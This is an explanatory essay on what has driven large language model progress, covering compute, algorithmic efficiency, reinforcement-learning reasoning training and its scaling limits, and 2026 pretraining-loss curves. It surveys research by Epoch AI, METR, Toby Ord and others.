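# What could drive AI progress after the scaling of reasoning models

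## What drives AI progress, and how did reasoning models change the pace?

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code one small piece at a time. Their abilities grew fast in the early 2020s and have grown faster since late 2024, when developers began training them to reason at length before answering. The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved these gains through more computing power (compute), more and better data, and better training methods. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes, and therefore about what would happen if one ran short.

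### How a model comes to solve a maths problem

Take a small problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5? The answer is 533.

A developer begins with pretraining. A neural network processes an enormous body of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and repeatedly predicts the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the prediction slightly. If the network gave a probability of one quarter to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is ln 4, or about 1.39, and a probability of one half would reduce the loss to about 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average over text that the developer held back from training. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the raw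 model compresses the information in text.

Textbooks and worked solutions are part of that text, so the pretrained network has learned a lot of arithmetic. But its training rewarded likely continuations, whether or not they were true. It may well respond to the problem with "The answer is 467" straight away, because a short, confident reply often follows a question like this. Suppose it reaches 533 in five out of a hundred attempts.

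The developer then uses reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards. The model attempts the problem, say, 64 times, and a small program gives each attempt a 1 if its final number is 533 and a 0 if it isn't. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. The developer repeats this over many thousands of problems. Nobody has to write or mark a solution, because the program checks only the final answer. But if all 64 attempts fail, the algorithm has no success to reinforce, and the model learns nothing useful from the problem.

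Reasoning training is RL of this kind in which the model can write at length before answering. In some attempts, the model adds the 333 multiples of 3 to the 199 multiples of 5, subtracts the 66 multiples of 15 because they were counted twice, and takes the result from 999: 333 + 199 − 66 = 466, and 999 − 466 = 533. Such attempts succeed more often than guesses, so training favours writing out intermediate steps, checking them and starting again after a mistake. This written reasoning is called a "chain of thought". OpenAI released the first models of this type, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

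The last ingredient is inference compute, the computing power a model uses after training. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a chain of thought of 2,000 tokens takes about a hundred times as much as a reply of 20. A user can also run the model ten times and keep the most common answer. Both methods improve accuracy by using more computation on a single problem, without changing the model's weights.

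### Inputs, methods and trends

A driver of progress is an input or method whose growth accounts for a large share of the gain in capability over some period. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a model's weights, is essential to training, but it isn't a driver of recent progress because it is decades old and explains none of the difference between a 2023 model and a 2026 one.

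Arguments about what drives AI progress often confuse inputs, methods and trends. Compute, data and researchers' labour are inputs, which a company can count and buy more of. Pretraining and RL are methods that turn inputs into capability. A trend is a record of the results over time, such as a yearly rise in test scores. "RL is driving progress" could mean that developers put more compute through an unchanged method, or that they improved the method at constant compute. These two kinds of progress would slow for different reasons, the first when developers run short of money for compute and the second when they run short of ideas.

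It is easy to mistake a trend in AI progress for its cause. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that both the horizon and compute grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Anyone who simply extends the horizon's trend is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that compute will also keep growing exponentially.

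### Growth accounting

Economists divide a country's growth among capital, labour and technology, and the same bookkeeping works for AI. Let C be the compute that goes into training a model and A its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how far a given amount of compute goes. Their product is effective compute:

E = C × A, and therefore ln E = ln C + ln A.

Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 6x. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 24x a year. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which lets us calculate each factor's share of the growth. Since ln 4 is 1.39 and ln 6 is 1.79, the total is 3.18, of which compute contributes 44% and efficiency 56%.

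Both figures in the example are uncertain. The 4 is a round assumption about training runs, and company accounts are a poor check on it because they show spending for the whole company, not the cost of training any one model. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's about tripled each year.

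The efficiency figure is harder still, and published estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year.

The lowest of these estimates comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. It covered only pretraining from 2012 to 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, estimates about 6 times a year. It models capability as k × ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is the gain from adding compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The paper estimates an average k of 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same recipe and differ only in compute, so differences in their capability should reflect compute alone. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying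 compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6.

The weak point of this estimate is k, which is based on twelve models from one company. Using only the Llama 2 family would put algorithmic progress at a factor of 4 a year, and using only Llama 3.1 would put it at about 20. Ho and colleagues report a full range of 1 to 50. In the worked example, with compute still growing by a factor of 4 a year, that range means algorithms could account for anywhere from none of the progress to 74% of it.

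The highest estimates are of how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates this rate using a composite index of benchmark scores. For each level on the index, it identifies the model that reached that level with the least compute so far, then fits a line through the successive record-holders from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year for the median level, and by a factor of nearly 60 in a weighted average.

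Unlike pioneers, followers know that the goal is attainable, and they can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Catch-up rates are therefore good evidence of how fast capabilities spread, but they should not be counted as progress at the frontier. In the discussion under the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the results vary too widely to trust, and the yearly gain at individual capability levels does range from 2 times to almost 30,000 times. When the author reran the analysis without two models that the critic suspected of distorting it, the average fell to 44 times and the median stayed at 16. The critic agreed that 3 times was too low for catch-up, but also argued that later models are better tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to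 inference, which a count of training compute misses.

The estimates also disagree because the measured gain from an algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a huge gain to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer in 2017 and 2018, and notes that the Transformer's advantage widens as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. "Mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each token, might save about a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations and three quarters of it in a run of 10^25. Someone who measures at the larger scale will therefore report faster progress than someone who measures at the smaller one, and will credit it to algorithms,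 although the gain would hardly have appeared without the extra compute.

So the 44% and 56% describe what happened in the example and do not predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. The effect of compute is also hard to separate from AI's own contribution to research. METR credited AI with 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share at under half after accounting for the growth in compute for experiments.

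People inside the companies see numbers that outsiders have to estimate. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates had typically been higher. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the limit covers RL as well as pretraining. A reply there notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

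Kaplan's account fits an outside guess in *My picture of the present in AI* that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80% of progress. The 80% figure is a strong claim, because if efficiency grows 6x a year, it implies that training compute grows only about 1.6x a year. That is possible if developers have limited the size of training runs while spending on other things. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with a large algorithmic share if much of the algorithmic progress came from experiments.

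### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. The first, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks on a single scale. It treats a model's benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores about 50%. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). The other three measures were the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics tests, and a similar index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

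Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Between them were a line with one bend, several smoothly accelerating curves, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch compared the curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to only the early AI models, recorded the error in its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated this to the end of the series.

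Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of separate lines fit best across those three, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. Several of the accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for the shape of the speed-up.

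WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on conditions like these. The comparison also had only about a year of earlier results, so a real change could have been missed. The pattern is still suggestive, because the measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and nobody has shown an equal speed-up in work that is hard to grade.

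Using results up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year, against 6 for the best non-reasoning models. Progress equal to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 takes about 17 months at the reasoning rate and more than three years at the non-reasoning rate. When o1-mini was released, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

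### Why the date does not identify the cause

The timeline alone can't show how much of the difference of 8 points a year came from reasoning training, because several changes happened at once. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers used more RL, models began to produce reasoning tokens, and inference compute rose. The curve would look the same if RL contributed five points and inference compute three, or if RL contributed three and inference compute five.

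The way Epoch sorted the models adds to the difficulty. Up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, it counted seven named models as reasoning models and all others as non-reasoning. It counted every later model as a reasoning model. The steeper line therefore also reflects whatever else developers improved between early 2025 and mid-2026, such as training data and the practice tasks for RL.

The dates also don't agree very well. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up in October. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an alarm. Their detector raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when run on artificial data that contained no acceleration. Differences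 of a few months may therefore mean little, or progress may have already been speeding up before reasoning models came out.

Comparisons that hold one possible cause constant are more informative than dates. A reader of the catch-up study observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 on the study's index with reasoning on and 41 with it off. Pretraining can't explain that gap because it is the same in both cases. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from Kaplan's data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, with nearly identical pretraining loss. Most frontier models can't be compared this cleanly, because developers that find several improvements have good reason to release them together.

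A single jump can be just as ambiguous. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd gives four explanations for an unusually large gain at Anthropic, each with different implications for future progress. The gain might be noise, or Anthropic catching up after falling behind. Anthropic might have made one exceptional increase in training compute, which brings future progress forward and cannot continue at the same rate. The models might have acquired general skill at long tasks, in which case progress on tests of such tasks should keep accelerating. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive, which Todd doubts.

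### Do drivers replace each other or add up?

In the accounting formula, sources of growth add on a log scale. On that view, an older trend still contributes 6 of the 14 points a year and a newer source contributes 8, so progress would fall back to its former pace if reasoning training stopped yielding gains. But developers may have moved compute and staff from larger pretraining runs to RL. In that case, the older trend would have faded and most of the 14 points would come from newer methods. If those methods stopped yielding gains, progress could be slower than it was in 2023.

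The gains from pretraining and RL might also multiply. RL can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one, so a better pretrained model gives RL more to work with. If so, neither contributes a fixed share of progress that could be subtracted from the total. The ECI record isn't enough to determine whether the gains multiply, because after February 2025 it doesn't separate out the progress that pretraining alone would have produced.

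## How much further can reasoning training scale?

Researchers began looking for a successor to reasoning training because they expected growth in its compute to slow. In 2024, developers spent so little on the reinforcement learning (RL) stage that they could increase it tenfold within months while adding little to their total costs. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out that this could continue only until the RL stage was as large as the biggest training runs. After that, RL compute could grow no faster than total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year.

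### When RL compute catches up

Public information was sparse. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, which preceded it by four months. Josh You took this to mean compute for reasoning training alone, because OpenAI's chart showed an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scoring about 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model with that little compute in total would have done very badly.

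DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that scored about as well as o1 and whose developer described its training, was the best guide to the absolute amount of compute used for reasoning training. Epoch AI estimated that its RL stage used roughly 6 × 10^23 operations, or about 20% of the compute for pretraining, and cost around $1 million. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23 operations for RL, less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 10^20, less than 0.01%. But Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on reasoning written by R1 and o3-mini respectively, so their small RL stages are weak evidence of how much compute it takes to advance the frontier.

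Suppose RL compute starts at 6 × 10^23 operations and the largest training runs start at 10^26, a gap of a factor of 167, or 2.22 powers of ten. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it gains three powers of ten a year, while the largest runs, growing fourfold a year, gain 0.60. The gap therefore closes at 2.40 powers of ten a year and disappears in about eleven months.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL stage of R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, at 3.75% of pretraining compute. That is about a fifth of Epoch AI's share for R1, but starting from the lower figure would delay convergence by less than four months.

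After convergence, a tenfold increase in compute takes 20 months instead of four. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, gains from this source will come a fifth as fast as before. Josh You says only that progress may slow. Better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains so far, in which case progress could continue after the rapid growth in compute ends. Progress could also stall before that growth slows if developers run out of suitable problems to train on.

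### The shape of the returns

How much a tenfold increase adds is an empirical question, and Khatri and colleagues made the first large attempt to answer it. They proposed this law for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems of the same kind, and C is the RL compute used so far. R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has risen halfway from R₀ to A. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

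For example, a model that starts at 0.2, with A = 0.6 and B = 1, scores 0.40 at C_mid. With ten times as much compute, it scores 0.2 + 0.4/1.1, or 0.564, a gain of 16 points. Another tenfold increase raises the score to 0.596, a gain of 3 points, and a third adds less than half a point.

This is hard to predict from the curve. The score also rises by 16 points between a tenth of C_mid and C_mid, so measurements at a tenth of C_mid, at C_mid and at ten times C_mid would fall on a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A developer who saw them might well plan on another 16 points from the next tenfold increase.

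Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with another 1,000 held back for measurement. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. The law can therefore forecast the effect of doubling or nearly tripling compute, but the bend in the worked example only shows up over a tenfold increase.

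They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe, which they refined into a version called ScaleRL. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it. The mixture-of-experts model overtook the smaller model using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Other refinements, such as different ways of normalising rewards, mostly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Since a pass rate can't exceed 100%, returns on any fixed set of problems must eventually diminish, but a developer with a better base model or harder problems starts on a new curve.

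*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) fits a different curve to results from 63 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. On this curve, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate by the same proportion, so the only ceiling is a perfect score. Larger models learned more efficiently, though the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters.

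In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a curve with a ceiling and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the first 200 steps of two training runs. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over those first 200 steps the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, as expected from the worked example. Afterwards, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that mixed in coding problems bent towards a ceiling. Both fits predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

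Returns also depend on how a developer allocates the compute. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing it among the number of problems in a batch, the number of attempts at each problem and the number of updates to the weights. As total compute grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. On hard problems, extra attempts helped because they produced rare successes that the algorithm could reinforce. In one set of runs, though, 512 attempts per problem did better than 2,048.

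The gains from RL also depend on the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) studies small chess models pretrained on human games and then trained with RL on puzzles. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew.

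The longest extrapolation comes from outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games and predicted their performance at up to 100 times the compute used for fitting. They measured performance by Elo, a rating with no upper limit that is based on how often one agent outscores another. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but average game score did not extrapolate well. So whether returns appear to diminish depends partly on how performance is measured. However, Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

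All the language-model experiments are small by 2026 standards. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero did, although on newer chips.

### Ord's two arguments

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has made the most detailed case that RL scales badly. The first part of his case, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is about how much information a model can learn from its training. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token. Specifying one token out of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain to be learned.

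In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole attempt provides at most one bit of information. Attempts around the time of o1 ran to more than 10,000 tokens, so each token provided less than 0.0001 bits, roughly 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, the difference is more than a millionfold. An attempt provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 5%, like that of the pretrained model on the divisibility problem earlier, an attempt provides 0.29 bits on average.

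Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that a grader can give partial credit, and that some bits are worth more than others. For example, knowing whether a proof works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord guesses that RL sacrifices breadth, making a model very good at what developers train it on but with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

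The evidence is mixed on whether RL in one domain improves performance in others. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics barely improved coding and science, and that it made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. These results don't show how far a model generalises after RL on hundreds of kinds of task.

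Low information alone doesn't explain why returns would diminish faster than in pretraining. If it multiplies the compute needed by a constant factor, the curve moves to the right on a logarithmic axis but its slope stays the same. The slope falls if that factor grows during training, for example because attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A gain that depends on the logarithm of steps is then half what it would be if length stayed constant.

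Half is also roughly what Ord found in OpenAI's charts. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared two ways of improving o1's score on AIME. Using 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. With a slope half as steep, RL needs twice as many powers of ten for the same gain:

- 10 times more RL compute is worth about 3 times more inference compute.
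- 10,000 times more RL compute is worth about 100 times more inference compute.
- A jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute, would need about 1,000 times more inference compute or 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

The last line also relies on older estimates of the trade-off between inference and training, one of them from board games. Taken literally, the figures from the o1 charts give a slope slightly above half, which lowers the 10,000 to about 4,300 and the 1,000,000 to nearly 300,000. Either way, a jump of that size through RL alone is unaffordable.

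Ord argues that RL has succeeded so far because it started from almost no compute. If RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and might be able to afford one or two more jumps.

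The other argument is that much of the benefit of RL comes from longer answers. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor, which was probably its base model. At equal length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, and those extra tokens add to the cost of every run. On this view, once RL compute stops growing quickly, the main way left to improve results with more compute is to let models think for longer, which keeps raising the cost per task.

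Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL gains come largely through longer outputs but disputes that the added cost will last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months. The essay estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls 5 to 10 times a year, so a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later. It acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate how capable small, cheap models are. Also, a fall in the cost of existing capabilities doesn't by itself make new ones affordable.

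The essay also gives reasons to doubt the exchange rates. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with little detail, and better algorithms can change the slope. Khatri and colleagues found that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of an older, widely used method, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost.

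A more basic difficulty is that Ord's exchange rates between RL and inference compute only apply where more inference compute could have matched the gain from RL. According to Epoch AI, RL has enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. Ord's rates are therefore best read as a rough but plausible summary of mathematics and coding tests that earlier models could already partly solve.

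### Does RL teach anything new?

If RL only brings out abilities the base model already has, more RL compute cannot raise performance above the ceiling set by pretraining. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time, so its pass@1 is 15.5%. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, it almost certainly solves both, so its pass@1,024 is nearly 100%. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises to 45% but its pass@1,024 falls to 50%.

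Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had few attempts, but that the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many. In a reply the same year, ProRL, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, about 2,000 steps, and reported that it solved problems the base model could not.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both effects. RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one coding test.

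They also compared the strategies that one model used before and after RL, with 16 answers to each question from each version. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. Those strategies may not be new, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that changing the frequency of existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems solved, so pass@k can't show whether RL creates abilities.

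Researchers can study the effects of RL more closely in chess because an engine can evaluate every move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL made the model more likely to play correct moves it already tended to play. On hard puzzles, RL raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never played, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, and that the model then combines them into chains of reasoning it could not complete before. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.6% of attempts. If RL raises the rate for each step to 90%, it solves the problem in 35% of attempts, even though it could already do each step before training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning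 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum for the harder case in which the model never succeeds, so standard RL has nothing to reinforce.

"Eliciting" and "teaching" may thus be two descriptions of the same change. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), subtitled "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", tests rival explanations by intervening on a base model as it attempts hard competition problems. A few decisions can change the outcome of a long solution. The change also matters more in practice than "mere elicitation" implies, because one correct solution among 1,024 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is.

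The evidence in this dispute suggests that RL can extend what a model does reliably, and sometimes what it can do at all, but that it works best where the base model already succeeds occasionally. To keep improving a model with RL, a developer needs a better base model or problems that progress gradually from ones the model can solve to ones it can't yet.

### Did returns fall in 2026?

The few results that developers have published show no plateau. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL training of its model MAI-Thinking-1 for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps", and reports rising scores on AIME and on hard coding problems. According to Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Meta's April 2026 report on Muse Spark also showed training scores rising linearly with the logarithm of RL steps. However, companies have good reason to publish their successful runs, and a log-linear trend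 still means that each equal gain requires a constant multiple of the steps needed for the one before.

Better algorithms, base models or training tasks could have kept benchmark scores rising even if the return on extra RL compute fell, so continued progress doesn't settle how much further reasoning training can scale. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude training runs in 2026 were modest in size suggests that much of Anthropic's progress did not depend on enormous RL runs. To separate the effect of RL compute from these other improvements, outsiders would need performance curves from the leading developers with the compute marked on the axis, and Ord notes that companies often treat such data as confidential.

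## Did pretraining become a driver again in 2026?

RL achieves more when it starts from a better base model, so a limit on pretraining would eventually hold back reasoning training too. In late 2024, many researchers thought this limit was close. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models going back several years, so outsiders can now check whether those researchers were right.

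### The case that pretraining was finished

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He argued that compute was growing but the supply of human text was not, because there is only one internet. A month earlier, newspapers had reported that OpenAI's next large model was improving less than the company had hoped.

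OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far, but smaller reasoning models beat it on mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributed this mainly to a lack of time. Post-training a larger, newer model takes a lot of experimentation and high-quality data, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something quickly because Anthropic led in coding. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI set larger pretraining runs aside because it had a faster way to improve its models, so the decision is weak evidence that larger runs had stopped working.

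Some writers disputed that pretraining was dead. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* cites open-source results in which RL worked much better on models with more pretraining compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that pretraining kept improving and just became boring next to RL.

### What a small fall in loss means

Raising e to the power of the pretraining loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A loss of 0.99, about what GPT-3.5 scored on OpenAI's test, gives a perplexity of 2.7, and a loss of 0.76, among the lowest OpenAI has reported, gives 2.1.

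A model that predicts tokens can also compress them, because a token takes fewer bits to store when the model gives it a higher probability. A million tokens of code take about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 and about 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76.

A small drop in average loss over four years can still reflect a large improvement, because most tokens in a program are easy, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a variable's name, and every model predicts them well. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on understanding what the program is for, and a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 10%. The loss on each of them drops by 2.3, but the average drops by only 0.023. The GPT-4.5 team reasoned similarly, according to Weights & Biases, which makes software for training models. The team held that a model can predict unseen data well only if it has found structure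 in it, so small reductions in loss can bring large changes in behaviour.

But the average doesn't show which tokens improved. It would also drop by 0.023 if every token became 2.3% more probable, and that might reflect little more than the model learning more about how a company formats its code.

### OpenAI's curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist published on 22 November, gives the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and of an unreleased internal model. The test text is code from OpenAI's codebase that the company keeps out of training. OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

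Pachocki argues that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. His essay calls progress on compression "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). As evidence, he links a model with a loss of about 0.76 to OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

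The history of the curve only partly fits this claim. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss then hardly moved for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 and concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Yet those years included large gains in competition mathematics and programming that surprised many people. The breakthroughs at a loss of 0.76 are better evidence for the claim, but the models that made them had also received more RL than their predecessors.

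Pretraining loss fell again from GPT-5.3 onwards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out the internal one. The bend fit best in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

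The slower figure averages two very different periods. Most of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the rate was close to zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The late-2024 view therefore described OpenAI's released base models quite accurately for more than a year after people began stating it, and Raschka's claim that pretraining never plateaued is hard to reconcile with that period. But the view's forecast that pretraining would bring little further improvement was wrong.

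### Why did the curve bend?

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) criticises METR's analysis for leaving out one possible explanation of the bend, that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed the problem with a model codenamed Spud in about March 2026, close to the bend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI could then apply this backlog of ideas, and the compute it had accumulated, in several quick steps. gw offers this as the null hypothesis and doesn't claim to know that it is true.

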